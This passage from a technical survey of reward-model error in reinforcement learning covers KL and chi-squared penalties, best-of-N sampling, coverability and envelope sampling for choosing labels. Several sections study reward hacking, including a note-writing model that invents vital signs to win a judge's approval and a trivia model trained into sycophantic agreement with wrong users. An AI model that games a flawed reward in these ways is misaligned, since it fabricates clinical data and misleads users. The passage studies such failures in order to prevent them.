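in units called nats. If the reference policy generated the data, D equals π_ref and the penalty also keeps the policy near D.

How much protection this gives depends on the distribution of the errors. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality for the logarithm gives

ln Σ π_ref exp(t e) ≥ Σ π (t e − ln(π/π_ref)) = t Σ π e − KL.

Rearranging gives Σ π e ≤ (KL + ln Σ π_ref exp(t e))/t. If the errors are approximately normal under the reference policy, with mean zero and standard deviation δ, the logarithm is t²δ²/2. Choosing t to minimize the bound then gives Σ π e ≤ δ√(2 KL). For a policy 6.2 nats from the reference, the learned reward can be too high by at most about 3.5δ on average.

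Without such a condition on the errors, the same 6.2 nats can do far more harm. Suppose the reference gives an answer a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 0.5 while reducing all other answers in proportion. The KL divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/10⁻⁶) + 0.5 ln 0.5 ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 ≈ 6.2 nats.

But χ² is about 0.25/10⁻⁶ = 250,000, so the policy can multiply δ by 500. KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while the error grows with the ratio itself.

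Suppose the rare answer has a true reward of 0 but R̂ assigns it 1, while every other answer has a true reward of 0.5, which R̂ predicts correctly. Then δ = √(10⁻⁶) = 0.001, which would look excellent in validation. The policy that gives the rare answer a probability of 0.5 has a predicted return of 0.75 and a true return of 0.25. The gap is 0.5, or 500δ, which attains the bound.

An ordinary KL penalty can lead to this policy. The policy that maximises the penalised reward is proportional to π_ref exp(R̂/β), so the odds of the rare answer over all the others combined are 10⁻⁶ × exp(0.5/β). Its probability is about 0.02 at β = 0.05, passes one half at β = 0.036, and is about 0.95 at β = 0.03, so a developer who lowers β in small steps gets little warning.

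### Penalising the χ² divergence instead

With a penalty of (β/2)χ², the ratio π/π_ref is linear in R̂, cut off at zero, rather than exponential. In the example with the rare answer and β = 0.036, the ratio is about 15, so the answer's probability is only 15 in a million. To raise it to 0.5, the developer would have to lower β to about one millionth.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) prove the general version of this contrast in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the KL-penalised policy can raise a probability by a factor of order exp(R_max/β). Combining the KL and χ² penalties limits the factor to order 1 + R_max/β.

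An example with four answers and 1,000 labelled comparisons illustrates the consequence. The reference policy gives probability 0.5 to a safe answer worth 0.5, 0.0005 to each of two risky answers, and 0.499 to a worthless one. The learner knows that one risky answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. With a probability of about 13%, none of the 2,000 sampled answers is risky, and the learned reward may then favour the wrong risky answer. If it does, the KL-penalised policy with β at most 0.072 gives that answer at least about as much probability as the safe one, and loses roughly 0.25 or more compared with always choosing the safe answer. The χ²-penalised policy with β = 0.032 gives the wrong answer a probability below 0.01 and loses less than 0.005.

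KL works tolerably here with a larger β, giving a loss of about 0.03 at β = 0.145. The paper also gives a more complicated construction in which KL fails for every β.

The χ² penalty works because it grows in line with the possible reward error. In a one-step problem, let C(π) = 1 + χ²(π‖D), and let π̂ now maximise the predicted return minus (β/2)C(π). Write C\* for C(π\*) and Ĉ for C(π̂). The predicted return of π\* exceeds that of π̂ by at most (β/2)(C\* − Ĉ), and the squared-error bound applies to each policy, so

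regret ≤ (β/2)(C\* − Ĉ) + δ√C\* + δ√Ĉ.

The terms with Ĉ sum to δ√Ĉ − (β/2)Ĉ, which is at most δ²/(2β) for any Ĉ. With β = δ/√C\*, the total is at most 2δ√C\*.

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of π̂. The data need to cover only the policy that the engineer wants to match, whereas an agent that optimises R̂ without a penalty also needs D to cover whatever policy maximises R̂. This step fails with a KL penalty, because Ĉ can be exponentially large in KL and no multiple of KL offsets δ√Ĉ. The χ² penalty also discourages good answers that are rare in the data. If the one-in-a-million answer were truly the best, C\* would be a million and the bound would be 2,000δ.

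In processes with many steps, it also matters whether the developer penalizes changes in action probabilities or in occupancies. In the earlier example, a robot reaches a state only after 20 correct choices in a row between two actions. A policy that always chooses correctly is only twice as likely to take each correct action as a reference that chooses at random, but it reaches the state about a million times as often. With each choice, a penalty on action probabilities grows by only 0.69 nats, while the ratio of occupancies doubles.

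*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares such penalties in five environments. Penalising differences in occupancy consistently worked better than penalising differences in action probabilities, and χ² often worked better than KL.

### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-N sampling leaves the reference policy unchanged. It draws k answers from that policy (N here counts pairs), scores each with R̂ and returns the highest-scoring one. An answer can be returned only if it is drawn, and the probability of drawing it is at most k times its probability under the reference policy. The coverage constant is therefore at most k, and the predicted and true returns differ by at most √k × δ.

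The KL divergence is a poor guide here as well. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier bound on it of ln k − 1 + 1/k for choosing the best of k draws. For 1,000 draws the bound is 5.9 nats, almost as much as the 6.2 nats of the policy that favours the rare answer. But choosing the best of 1,000 draws multiplies δ by at most 32, compared with 500 for that policy.

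Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a lower bound on the regret of any procedure that has access only to a reference policy and an imperfect reward model. For every reference policy and every C from 16 up to the largest coverage that any policy attains, some true reward and learned reward leave the procedure with a regret of at least δ√C/4 against a policy with coverage C or less. To see why, suppose the reference chooses uniformly among C answers and R̂ is zero for all of them, while one answer, unknown to the procedure, is worth δ√C and the rest are worth nothing. The root-mean-square error is δ, and no procedure can do better than guess, so the average regret over the possible positions of the good answer is (1 − 1/C)δ√C. By the general bound of δ√C/4, the χ² penalty's guarantee of 2δ√C\* is within a factor of eight of the best possible.

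Best-of-N sampling often falls short of this. With k draws and rewards up to 1, its regret is at most C\*/k + √k × δ, apart from logarithms and constants. More draws make a good answer more likely to be among the candidates, but also add rare answers that R̂ may overrate. The best choice of k gives a regret of order (C\*δ²)^(1/3). With δ = 0.001 and a small C\*, this is of order 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the optimal procedure. The paper proves that best-of-N cannot avoid this slower rate with any number of draws, and that in some problems its regret grows as √k × δ. If the coverage constant K\* is also small, a suitable k achieves a regret of √K\* × δ, up to logarithms.

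The same paper shows how to apply a χ² penalty by accepting or rejecting sampled answers, without training the model. In its experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of draws increased. The penalised method's accuracy did not fall in this way.

Aminian and colleagues study a softer version of best-of-N that picks among the draws at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely. Their regret bound contains the coverage of both optima, as the decomposition into d̂ and d\* suggests. For ordinary best-of-N, however, the bound depends on the largest error E instead of δ. In the limit of infinitely many draws, it becomes E times the sum of the square roots of the two coverage terms. Since neither term can be less than 1, the elementary bound 2E from |d̂ − d\*| is at least as tight. In their experiment with a small language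 model, performance fell with many draws when the reward model was weak, and the softer choice reduced the decline.

### When training does not reach the optimum

All the regret bounds for unpenalised optimisation assume that the agent finds an optimal policy for R̂. If it stops at a worse policy, the sum Σ (d\* − d̂) R̂ in the decomposition may be positive and can no longer be dropped. The regret can then exceed the reward-error term by as much as the difference between the optimal return under R̂ and the agent's return under R̂.

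Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that this shortfall can persist for a very long time even when the reward is exact. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with noiseless gradients on a single prompt for which the starting model produces a best answer at least one time in six. The number of steps needed to come permanently within ε′ of the best return is exponential in 1/√ε′. Expected reward rises throughout the early phase, but the best answer becomes exponentially rare because other good answers gain probability faster. The gradient then almost vanishes. They call this "coverage collapse" and prove that a KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent it. Best-of-N sampling from the same starting model would find a best answer within a few draws.

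The theorem is about optimisation and does not involve reward error, but collapse would also harm reward learning that gets its data from the trained policy. If engineers label only the current policy's outputs, D gives the best answer the same tiny probability as the policy does, and K\* becomes exponentially large.

One remedy is to reset the reference to the latest policy at regular intervals and use a strong penalty between resets. If each round comes close enough to its own optimum, then for most prompts every intermediate policy produces best answers at least half as often as the starting model, and the final shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of rounds. With a learned reward, resetting has a drawback that this guarantee does not cover. When every round reaches its optimum exactly, t rounds with coefficient β produce the same policy as one round with coefficient β/t.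 In the example of the rare overrated answer, 28 rounds with β = 1 raise the answer's probability above one half, even though each round looks very cautious on its own.

### Why typical cases can be milder

The bounds cover the most harmful placement of errors that ε or δ permits, so a learned reward may do much better than they guarantee. Huang, Block and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of reward quality, so their bounds may be conservative.

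A clear margin between the best policy and the rest helps a great deal to limit regret, as do independent errors spread over many state-action pairs. Suppose each action in the ten-action problem has an independent normal error with mean zero and a standard deviation chosen so that the expected absolute error is again 0.101. The agent chooses wrongly only if some bad action's error exceeds the good action's by more than 1, which is 5.6 standard deviations of the difference. The probability of this is about one in ten million, although the same average error guaranteed a regret of 1 when it was all at one bad action. Even with a million bad actions, the probability is only about 1%.

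How much a change of policy multiplies the reward error depends largely on the tails of the error distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors have light tails, the optimal policy reaches arbitrarily high true reward as the KL penalty weakens. When the tails are heavy, some policies obtain arbitrarily high learned reward but no more true reward than the reference policy. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to answers with a combined reference probability of 10⁻¹² has a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.22 nats. If rewards are unbounded, the error at those answers can be a million times δ, which adds 10,000δ to the predicted return.

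Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They warn that this may not last, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in practice and future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

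## Which sampling distribution gives the smallest constant

A guarantee made before fitting the reward has to use the largest coverage constant among all the policies under consideration. Write K_D for this constant, which depends on D. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call the smallest achievable value coverability:

κ = min over D of K_D, where K_D = max over policies π and pairs (s,a) of d_π(s,a)/D(s,a).

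They define it separately for each time step of an episode and take the worst value over all steps. The argument below works for any collection of distributions over pairs, so it also covers discounted occupancy distributions.

### Coverability is a sum of reachabilities

Finding κ looks like a search over all distributions, but there is a formula for the answer. Let the reachability r(s,a) of a pair be the largest share that any of the policies gives it. Then

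κ = Σ r(s,a).

For any D, the definition of K_D gives r(s,a) ≤ K_D × D(s,a) at every pair. Because D sums to one, adding over pairs gives Σr ≤ K_D, so κ cannot be smaller than Σr. The distribution D\* = r/Σr, which samples each pair in proportion to its reachability, achieves this value. For every policy, d_π/D\* = (d_π/r) × Σr, which is at most Σr because d_π never exceeds r. D\* is the only distribution that achieves Σr, because any other D gives some reachable pair less probability than D\* does, and r/D then exceeds κ at that pair.

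Each reachability is at most 1, so κ is at most N. It equals 1 when there is only one policy. Xie and colleagues illustrate κ by drawing each policy's occupancy distribution as a curve over the pairs, so that κ is the area under the upper outline of all the curves. This area is larger when the policies overlap less in the pairs they visit.

The fruit-picking robot can spend all its time working in the near field under one policy, and up to 0.9 of its time working in the far field under another. If it shuttles forever, it spends 0.526 of its time travelling out and 0.474 travelling back, and no policy gives either a larger share. Its coverability is therefore 1 + 0.526 + 0.9 + 0.474 = 2.9. The uniform distribution has a constant of 4, and the skewed distribution from the earlier examples has a constant of 45.

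Sampling from D\* also settles a difficulty with those examples, where a more even D lowered the constant but raised the average error by about as much. Under D\* the product of the two is κ × Σ D\*|e| = Σ r|e|, so the regret bound becomes

regret ≤ (1/(1−γ)) Σ r(s,a) |e(s,a)|.

The bound under D\* is a sum that weights each error in proportion to r, the most time any policy could spend where the error occurs. Since r is at most K_D × D, this sum is never larger than K_D times the average error under any other D. So D\* gives the tightest bound of this form for every fixed R̂. For example, an unmatched bonus of 3 for travelling to the far field gives a bound of 67.5 under the skewed distribution, 30 under the uniform one and 15.8 under D\*, while the actual regret is 9.

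No distribution D can guarantee a smaller constant if every state offers at least two actions. Because the reachabilities sum to κ and D sums to 1, some reachable pair has r ≥ κD. Let the true reward be ε/D at that pair and zero elsewhere, and let R̂ be zero everywhere. The average error is then ε. Every policy is optimal for R̂, including one that never takes the rewarded action, while the best policy has a return of rε/((1−γ)D). Under the cautious convention for ties, the regret is therefore at least κε/(1−γ). If D is zero at that pair, the average error does not bound the regret. A better guarantee requires knowing more about the rewards, for example that they are too small to allow an error of ε/D, or considering fewer policies.

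### A two-step example

An agent first chooses one of four actions. Each action leads to the same common state with probability 0.9 and to a different rare state with probability 0.1. In each of these five states, the agent chooses between two actions, and only this second choice earns a reward. The second step therefore has ten state-action pairs, and there is no discounting.

Every policy reaches the common state with probability 0.9 and can then take either action there, so both common pairs have reachability 0.9. To reach a given rare state as often as possible, the agent always takes the matching first action, which succeeds with probability 0.1. The eight rare pairs therefore have reachability 0.1, and

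κ = 2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.6.

The best distribution gives each common pair a probability of 0.9/2.6, about 0.346, and each rare pair 0.1/2.6, about 0.038. Under the uniform distribution, the largest ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which occurs at a common pair.

| Sampling distribution | Each common pair | Each rare pair | Factor 1/Dₘᵢₙ | Coverage constant K_D | Largest 1 + χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 8.2 |
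| In proportion to reachability | 0.346 | 0.038 | 26 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Running the policies, each action equally often | 0.45 | 0.0125 | 80 | 8 | 2.6 |

The smallest-probability bound ranks the first two distributions in the wrong order for this process. It guarantees a regret of at most 10ε under uniform sampling and 26ε under the best distribution, whereas the coverage constants give 9ε and 2.6ε. The factor 1/Dₘᵢₙ comes from replacing the share of time a policy spends at a pair with 1, as if some policy could spend all its time at the rarest pair. Here no policy can spend more than a tenth of its time at any rare pair, so the replacement inflates the factor tenfold. Setting r = 1 at every pair in the formula for κ gives N, and the best distribution is then uniform. Uniform sampling is therefore the right choice for an engineer who knows nothing about the transitions, but one who knows them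 can get a smaller constant from another distribution.

If the engineer accepts any R̂ with an average error of at most 0.01, then under uniform sampling an accepted R̂ can be wrong by 0.1 at a common pair, and the agent can lose 0.09 as a result. Under the best distribution, an accepted R̂ can be wrong by 0.029 at a common pair or by 0.26 at a rare one, and the agent loses at most 0.026 in either case. This distribution samples each pair in proportion to how often the agent can reach it, so the error allowed at a pair is inversely proportional to that frequency.

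Those larger errors matter if someone reuses R̂ in a different process. If a change in the transitions made it possible to reach a rare state every time, the coverage constant of the old distribution would rise from 2.6 to 26, while that of uniform sampling would rise only from 9 to 10. An engineer who expects the dynamics to change, or who needs every reward to be accurate, still has reason to keep the smallest sampling probability high.

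### Why a huge state space can be harmless

There are far more possible camera images than situations they depict. Suppose each of the five second-step states can appear as any of a million images, and no image belongs to two states. There are now ten million image-action pairs, so 1/Dₘᵢₙ is at least ten million under every distribution. But κ is still 2.6, because the reachability of an image-action pair is the reachability of the underlying state-action pair times the probability of the image given the state, and these probabilities sum to one for each state.

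Xie and colleagues prove in general that, for processes of this kind, known as block Markov decision processes, coverability is at most the number of hidden states times the number of actions, however many observations there are. They also prove that adding noise the agent cannot influence, such as weather behind a window, to the state does not increase κ, even though a policy may react to the weather. If the whole course of the weather is fixed, the agent follows an ordinary policy in the original process, so it reaches a given pair with at most the original reachability. Multiplying this bound by the probability of today's weather and summing over all kinds of weather again gives the original total. Adding twenty irrelevant yes-or-no features multiplies N by about a million and does not change κ.

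Uniform sampling lacks this robustness. If the common state has only one image while each rare state has a million, the uniform distribution puts almost all its samples on the rare states, and its constant is about 7.2 million. To get a constant of 2.6, the engineer draws a hidden state and action from the best distribution and then draws an image of that state. A small κ only limits how much regret a given average error can cause. Making the average error small over ten million pairs still takes many labels unless the engineer can assume that similar images have similar rewards.

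### When nobody knows the dynamics

If the transition probabilities are known, the engineer can compute the reachability of a pair by solving a problem in which that pair has reward 1 and all others have reward 0. The optimal return times 1−γ is r(s,a), so solving N such problems gives D\*. Without the transition probabilities, the engineer must explore, and the only way to learn that a pair is easy to reach is to find a policy that reaches it. The state that takes 20 correct choices in a row to reach has high reachability, but random exploration almost never finds it.

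Sampling in proportion to the estimated reachabilities still gives a constant of at most 4κ if each estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. But if the engineer overlooks a reachable pair, the constant is infinite. Drawing half of the samples uniformly and the rest from the estimated distribution guarantees a constant of at most 2N, whatever the engineer overlooked, and at most twice that of the estimated distribution alone.

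If an agent sees true rewards while it explores, nobody needs to find D\*. Xie and colleagues analyse an existing algorithm, GOLF, which keeps every candidate value function consistent with the data so far and follows the most optimistic one. Over T episodes, its cumulative regret grows as √(κT), apart from factors that depend on the episode length and the logarithm of the number of candidates, and smaller logarithmic factors. They count a pair as unfamiliar until the summed probabilities of visiting it reach κD\*. The visit that crosses this threshold brings the sum to at most 2κD\*, so the probabilities of unfamiliar visits, summed over all pairs, total at most 2κ for each time step of the episode. The result also requires the set of candidates to be closed under one-step backups, which they say may be hard to arrange. GOLF yields a good policy, but an engineer who wants to certify a separately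 learned reward still has to draw labels from a distribution with a known constant.

Collecting those labels by running policies adds a further restriction, because D\* need not be the occupancy distribution of any mixture of policies. In the two-step example, D\* gives the rare states a total of 0.31, but policies spend only 0.1 of their time there. The best mixture gives each rare pair 0.0125, for a constant of 8. The gap can be much wider. With 100 first actions, each leading to its own rare state with probability 0.01, κ is 3.98 and the best constant from running policies is 200. For the robot, the restriction makes little difference, raising the best constant only from 2.9 to 3.0.

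In *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024) avoid the restriction by averaging the ratio d_π/D over the policy's own visits instead of taking its maximum. Apart from an adjustable term, their objective is 1 + χ², the factor that multiplies squared errors. They prove that some mixture of policies always keeps its largest value at or below κ. In the two-step example, running the policies equally often gives 2.6, the same as D\*. An engineer who measures squared error and can only run policies therefore has the same guarantee in that example as one with a simulator. The restriction weakens the guarantee there only when the engineer relies on the average absolute error.

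Amortila and colleagues contrast this with an objective implicit in earlier work by Jin and colleagues, which makes the least-visited state as likely as possible and so resembles the smallest-probability bound. If no policy reaches some state more than once in a million episodes, the value of that objective is at least a million. The objective of Amortila and colleagues compares a policy's visits with the mixture's. Its adjustable term excludes states that are rare under every policy, which adds a small amount to the error bound.

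When the transitions are known, ordinary reinforcement learning can compute a good mixture. The method starts from a reference distribution with a known constant and repeatedly trains a policy on an artificial reward, which is high at pairs that the earlier policies have visited too little relative to the reference. When the transitions are unknown, other algorithms can explore and build the mixture at the same time. The amount of exploration they need depends on coverability rather than on the number of states.

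### One state with many actions

Coverability does not remove the dependence on the number of actions. With one state and N actions, a policy can take any action with probability 1, so every reachability is 1 and κ = N. Whatever D the engineer picks, some action has probability at most 1/N, so an average error of ε allows an error of at least Nε on that action. If that error makes a worthless action appear as good as the best one, the agent may choose it and lose at least Nε. The constant of 10 for uniform sampling in the earlier ten-action problem was therefore the best possible.

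κ does not always grow with the number of states. If the states arise regardless of what the agent does, as customers' queries do, κ equals the number of actions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that coverability over pairs, the version used here, and coverability over states alone are related by a factor of the number of actions. In the two-step example, the state version is 0.9 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.3, and multiplying by the two actions gives 2.6 for the pair version.

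For a language model that answers prompts, the actions are whole answers, and there are too many to list. Coverability over all policies is then so large that the error bound is useless at any achievable average error. A useful constant requires a smaller set of policies. For example, if training can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of L, then every reachability is at most L times the reference probability, so κ is at most L.

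### Envelope sampling

Post-training with a KL penalty produces a smaller set of this kind. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) work out which outputs to label in this setting. A developer has a reference model π_ref and a cheap judge, usually another language model, with reward R₀. Experts can supply the true reward R for only a few outputs. The developer draws outputs from D, has experts label them, uses the labels to correct the judge, and trains against the corrected reward R̂.

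The optimisation pressure λ is the inverse of the KL coefficient β. We assume that training on a reward f reaches the exact optimum π_f, which is proportional to π_ref exp(λf). Regret is how far the model trained on the learned reward R̂ falls short of π_R, the model trained the same way on the true reward R, when both are scored by the penalised objective, true reward minus KL/λ. This regret equals KL(π_R̂‖π_R)/λ.

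To bound it, let Δ = R − R̂ and move from the corrected reward to the true one along f_t = R̂ + tΔ, with t running from 0 to 1. Let A(t) = ln Σ π_ref exp(λf_t). Differentiating twice gives A″(t) = λ² × Var(Δ), with the variance taken under the model π_f for f = f_t. The KL divergence equals

A(1) − A(0) − A′(0) = ∫₀¹ (1−t) A″(t) dt.

Let K be the largest ratio between the probability that any model on this path gives to an output and the probability under D. This is the coverage factor. Each variance along the path is at most K times the variance under D, and 1−t integrates to 1/2, so

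penalised regret ≤ (λ/2) × K × Var_D(R̂ − R).

The bound contains the squared error, whereas the bounds for unpenalised optimisation contain its square root. Under the penalty, a small change in the reward shifts the model only slightly, and a slight shift away from the optimum lowers the objective very little. The factor λ limits this advantage because it makes the bound grow as the penalty weakens. An error that is the same for every output has zero variance and, like shaping, does no harm.

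The path depends on R, which the developer does not know. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore take a convex set of rewards assumed to contain both R and R̂, and minimise the largest ratio over the models that training on these rewards could produce. The best distribution gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any of these models gives it. They call this distribution the envelope and derive it from a theorem that Shtarkov proved for data compression in 1987. The proof is the one given above for coverability, with trained models in place of policies.

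For any fixed R̂, the envelope also minimises the product of this worst-case factor and the variance, by the same comparison used to prove that D\* is best for the average error. In practice, R̂ depends on which outputs the developer labelled and how they corrected the judge. The theorem does not specify how to make this correction.

### The distribution and how to sample it

The set they choose contains all rewards that differ from the judge's by a function with variance at most M² under π₀, the model trained against the uncorrected judge, and with a range of at most S. For an output with probability s under π₀, the most favourable such function raises the reward of that output alone, by σ = min(M/√(s(1−s)), S). The highest probability the output can reach is therefore

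s / (s + (1−s) exp(−λσ)).

Dividing by s gives a weight between 1 and exp(λS) that falls as s rises, so the envelope is π₀ with probability moved towards its rarer outputs. If λS = 3 and M is large enough not to matter, an output with probability 0.5 has weight 1.9, one with probability 0.01 has weight 16.9, and one with probability 0.0001 has weight 20.0. The highest probabilities sum to at most exp(λS), so the coverage factor stays finite however many outputs exist. Without the limit S, the envelope would be almost uniform over the rare outputs, and sampling from it would be impractical when the outputs are texts.

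The developer can sample the envelope by drawing outputs from π₀ and accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by exp(λS). This requires only the probability of each output, which a language model provides. When the range limit S is the active one, the acceptance probability is 1/(1 + s(exp(λS) − 1)), so the procedure mostly discards the outputs that are most likely under π₀. When λS is large, it can discard nearly all outputs. Alternatively, the developer can train π_ref on the judge's reward plus a bonus of (1/λ) ln(weight). The exact optimum of this objective is the envelope.

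### Measured results

In the first experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of consultations, and a second model judged how complete they were. The judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, whether or not anyone had measured them. In one transcript, the doctor called the vital signs normal without giving numbers. The note contained invented readings for blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation, and the judge gave it full marks. Such notes were rare before training. For each sampling method, Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes, had a stronger model rewrite the judge's instructions using the labels, and trained the note-writer against the new judge. They repeated this with three random seeds.

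After 128 training updates with labels from the original model, 19.8% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs, compared with 1.6% before training, and the quality score fell from 0.651 to 0.563. With labels from the envelope, the share was 1.0% and the quality score was 0.658. The difference in quality was 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. After 32 updates there was no clear difference. The envelope labels prevented the damage from further training but hardly improved the notes beyond their starting quality. Another language model supplied the quality scores and the expert labels, so the experiment does not show whether doctors would agree.

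In the second experiment, a language model chose between a right and a wrong answer to trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in the wrong one. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first and 37.7% after optimisation against the uncorrected judge with λ = 4. The correction replaced the judge's score with the true score for each labelled answer, and the researchers calculated the optimised model exactly, so only the choice of labels differed between methods.

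An obvious alternative is to label outputs of π₀ itself, which is the envelope without the reweighting. This is close to the common practice of labeling the latest model's outputs.

| Source of labelled outputs | Wrong answers after 256 draws | Average draws to label all 116 answers | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, of 192 | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | at least 14,200 | 29 | 0.589 |
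| Model trained against the judge | 4.8% | 1,055 | 1 | 0.680 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 | 4 | 0.666 |

The figures for notes are from 64 updates. In both tasks, most of the benefit comes from labelling the outputs that optimisation leads to. In the trivia task, wrong answers make up about 3% of the original model's output and half of the envelope's, which accounts for the roughly thirtyfold difference in draws. For the clinical notes, the reweighting had no measurable benefit. The difference in quality between the last two rows is within the noise, and notes from the envelope version contained about one more unsupported claim each. The developers had tuned the sampler to accept 80% of proposals, and the two methods had 17 of their 24 labelled notes in common.

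The reweighting matters more when the judge overrates several outputs to different degrees. In one simulation, the judge gave four bad outputs rewards of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, and the model trained against it concentrated on the first. Labelling that model's outputs corrected one error and left the penalised regret above 3.4, compared with about 4.0 without correction. Sampling from the envelope brought the regret below 0.2 within 64 labels. But the researchers set M and S in this simulation using the true rewards, which a developer would not have. They acknowledge that nobody can usually verify that R lies within the chosen distance of the judge. If the true reward lies outside the set, it may call for a model that gives high probability to outputs the envelope rarely samples, and the bound with the envelope's constant then no longer holds.

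Rejection sampling was also inefficient in the simulation, needing about 13 million proposals for each accepted one at λ = 2 with five possible outputs. Training on the bonus reproduced the envelope in all 1,458 test runs with exact natural-gradient steps, which adjust for how strongly each parameter affects the distribution. With Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, and gradients estimated from samples, it succeeded in 1,026. All these tests used output spaces small enough to enumerate, and Dandapanthula and colleagues leave a version that works at the scale of a language model to future work.

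## How many labels a sampling distribution needs

The bounds so far treat the average error as known. In practice an engineer has a finite set of noisy labels, and the sampling distribution D also determines how many of them each state-action pair receives. From here on, each guarantee allows an error of ε and may fail with probability δ.

### Labels for each pair

Suppose that labels are independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have the pair's true reward as their mean. The engineer uses the average of n labels as R̂(s,a). To bound the chance that this average is too high by ε or more, apply Markov's inequality to exp(t Σ(y − R)) for some t > 0:

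Pr(R̂ − R ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−tnε) × (E exp(t(y − R)))ⁿ.

The function ln E exp(t(y − R)) is zero at t = 0, and so is its slope. Its second derivative is the variance of y under a reweighted distribution on the same interval, which is at most 1/4. Integrating twice shows that the function is at most t²/8. With t = 4ε, the bound becomes exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers averages that are too low, and together the two cases give Hoeffding's inequality:

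Pr(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The engineer wants all N estimates to be good at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the N separate chances, 2N exp(−2nε²). This is at most δ if every pair has

n ≥ ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²)

labels. For ten pairs, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, n is ln(400)/0.02, or about 300 labels per pair and 3,000 in all.

The number of labels needed per pair, n, grows only logarithmically with the number of pairs. With a million pairs, each needs about 875 labels, less than three times as many as with ten pairs, although the total is then 875 million. Accuracy has a larger effect, since halving ε quadruples n. For the fruit-picking robot, an error of 0.1 at every pair guarantees only that its regret is at most 2. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.2, the engineer needs an error of 0.01 and about 25,000 labels per pair.

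Hoeffding's inequality gives a label count that is sufficient for the noisiest possible labels and somewhat higher than even those require. If every label in the ten-pair example is a yes or no with even odds, a normal approximation gives a requirement of about 200 labels per pair instead of 300. If the labels have no noise, one per pair is enough.

### The price of an uneven distribution

With a simulator, the engineer can ask for exactly 300 labels at each pair. If the pairs are drawn at random from D, a pair (s,a) gets M × D(s,a) labels on average after M draws. Suppose D gives one of the ten pairs a probability of 0.01 and each of the others 0.11. The rare pair needs 30,000 draws to collect 300 labels on average, and by then each of the others has about 3,300.

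With 30,000 draws, the rare pair still gets too few labels about half of the time, because its count varies with a standard deviation of 17. With 35,000 draws, this happens less than half a percent of the time. In general, the total number of draws needed is roughly ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²Dₘᵢₙ). The factor 1/Dₘᵢₙ is the same one that converts average error into largest error.

An engineer who cares only about return does not need every reward to be equally accurate. If labels have a standard deviation of at most σ, the expected absolute error after n labels is at most σ/√n. The regret is at most Σ r|e|/(1−γ), where r(s,a) is the pair's reachability, the largest share of time that any policy spends there. Splitting M labels in proportion to D therefore gives

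expected regret ≤ (σ/((1−γ)√M)) Σ r(s,a)/√D(s,a).

When D minimizes the sum, moving a little probability from one pair to another must not change it. That requires r/D^(3/2) to be equal at all pairs, so the best D is proportional to r^(2/3).

In the earlier two-step example, two common pairs have reachability 0.9 and eight rare pairs have 0.1. The example has no discounting, so the factor 1/(1−γ) drops out. The last column below shows how many labels are needed to reduce the bound on expected regret to 0.1 when σ = 0.5 and each pair receives its expected number of labels.

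| Distribution of labels | Each common pair | Each rare pair | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to r^(2/3) | 0.260 | 0.060 | 1,155 |
| Proportional to r | 0.346 | 0.038 | 1,274 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,690 |
| Running the policies | 0.45 | 0.0125 | 2,420 |

Sampling in proportion to r, which gives the smallest coverage constant, needs only 10% more labels than the best choice. Uniform sampling needs 46% more, even though its coverage constant is 9 rather than 2.6. The gap in labels is smaller because the coverage constant is set by the case where all the error is at the worst pair, whereas independent label noise spreads error over all pairs. The choice of D therefore matters less to an engineer who estimates each reward separately than to one who has to certify an R̂ of unknown origin.

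### Pairs that never come up

If a pair has probability p of being drawn, the probability that it never appears in M draws is (1−p)ᴹ. When N pairs are sampled uniformly and k are still unseen, the next new pair takes N/k draws on average. Seeing every pair therefore takes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) draws on average, which is about 29 for ten pairs. By the union bound, 51 draws are enough to see all ten with 95% confidence. If one of the ten has a probability of 0.01, seeing them all takes just over 100 draws on average and 299 for 95% confidence.

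For a thousand pairs, uniform sampling needs about 9,900 draws to see every pair at least once with 95% confidence. If the probabilities are proportional to 1/rank, as in the earlier comparison, it takes roughly 57,000. These draws are enough if the labels are noise-free. With noisy labels, reaching accuracy ε takes roughly 1/(2ε²) times as many, or 50 times as many for ε = 0.1.

The average error can become small long before every pair has been drawn. After M draws, the expected total probability under D of the unseen pairs is Σ D(1−D)ᴹ, summed over all pairs, and no term exceeds 1/(eM). For ten pairs and 1,000 draws, the total is at most 0.0037, whatever D is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unseen pairs add at most 0.0037 to the expected average error.

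### When the data are demonstrations

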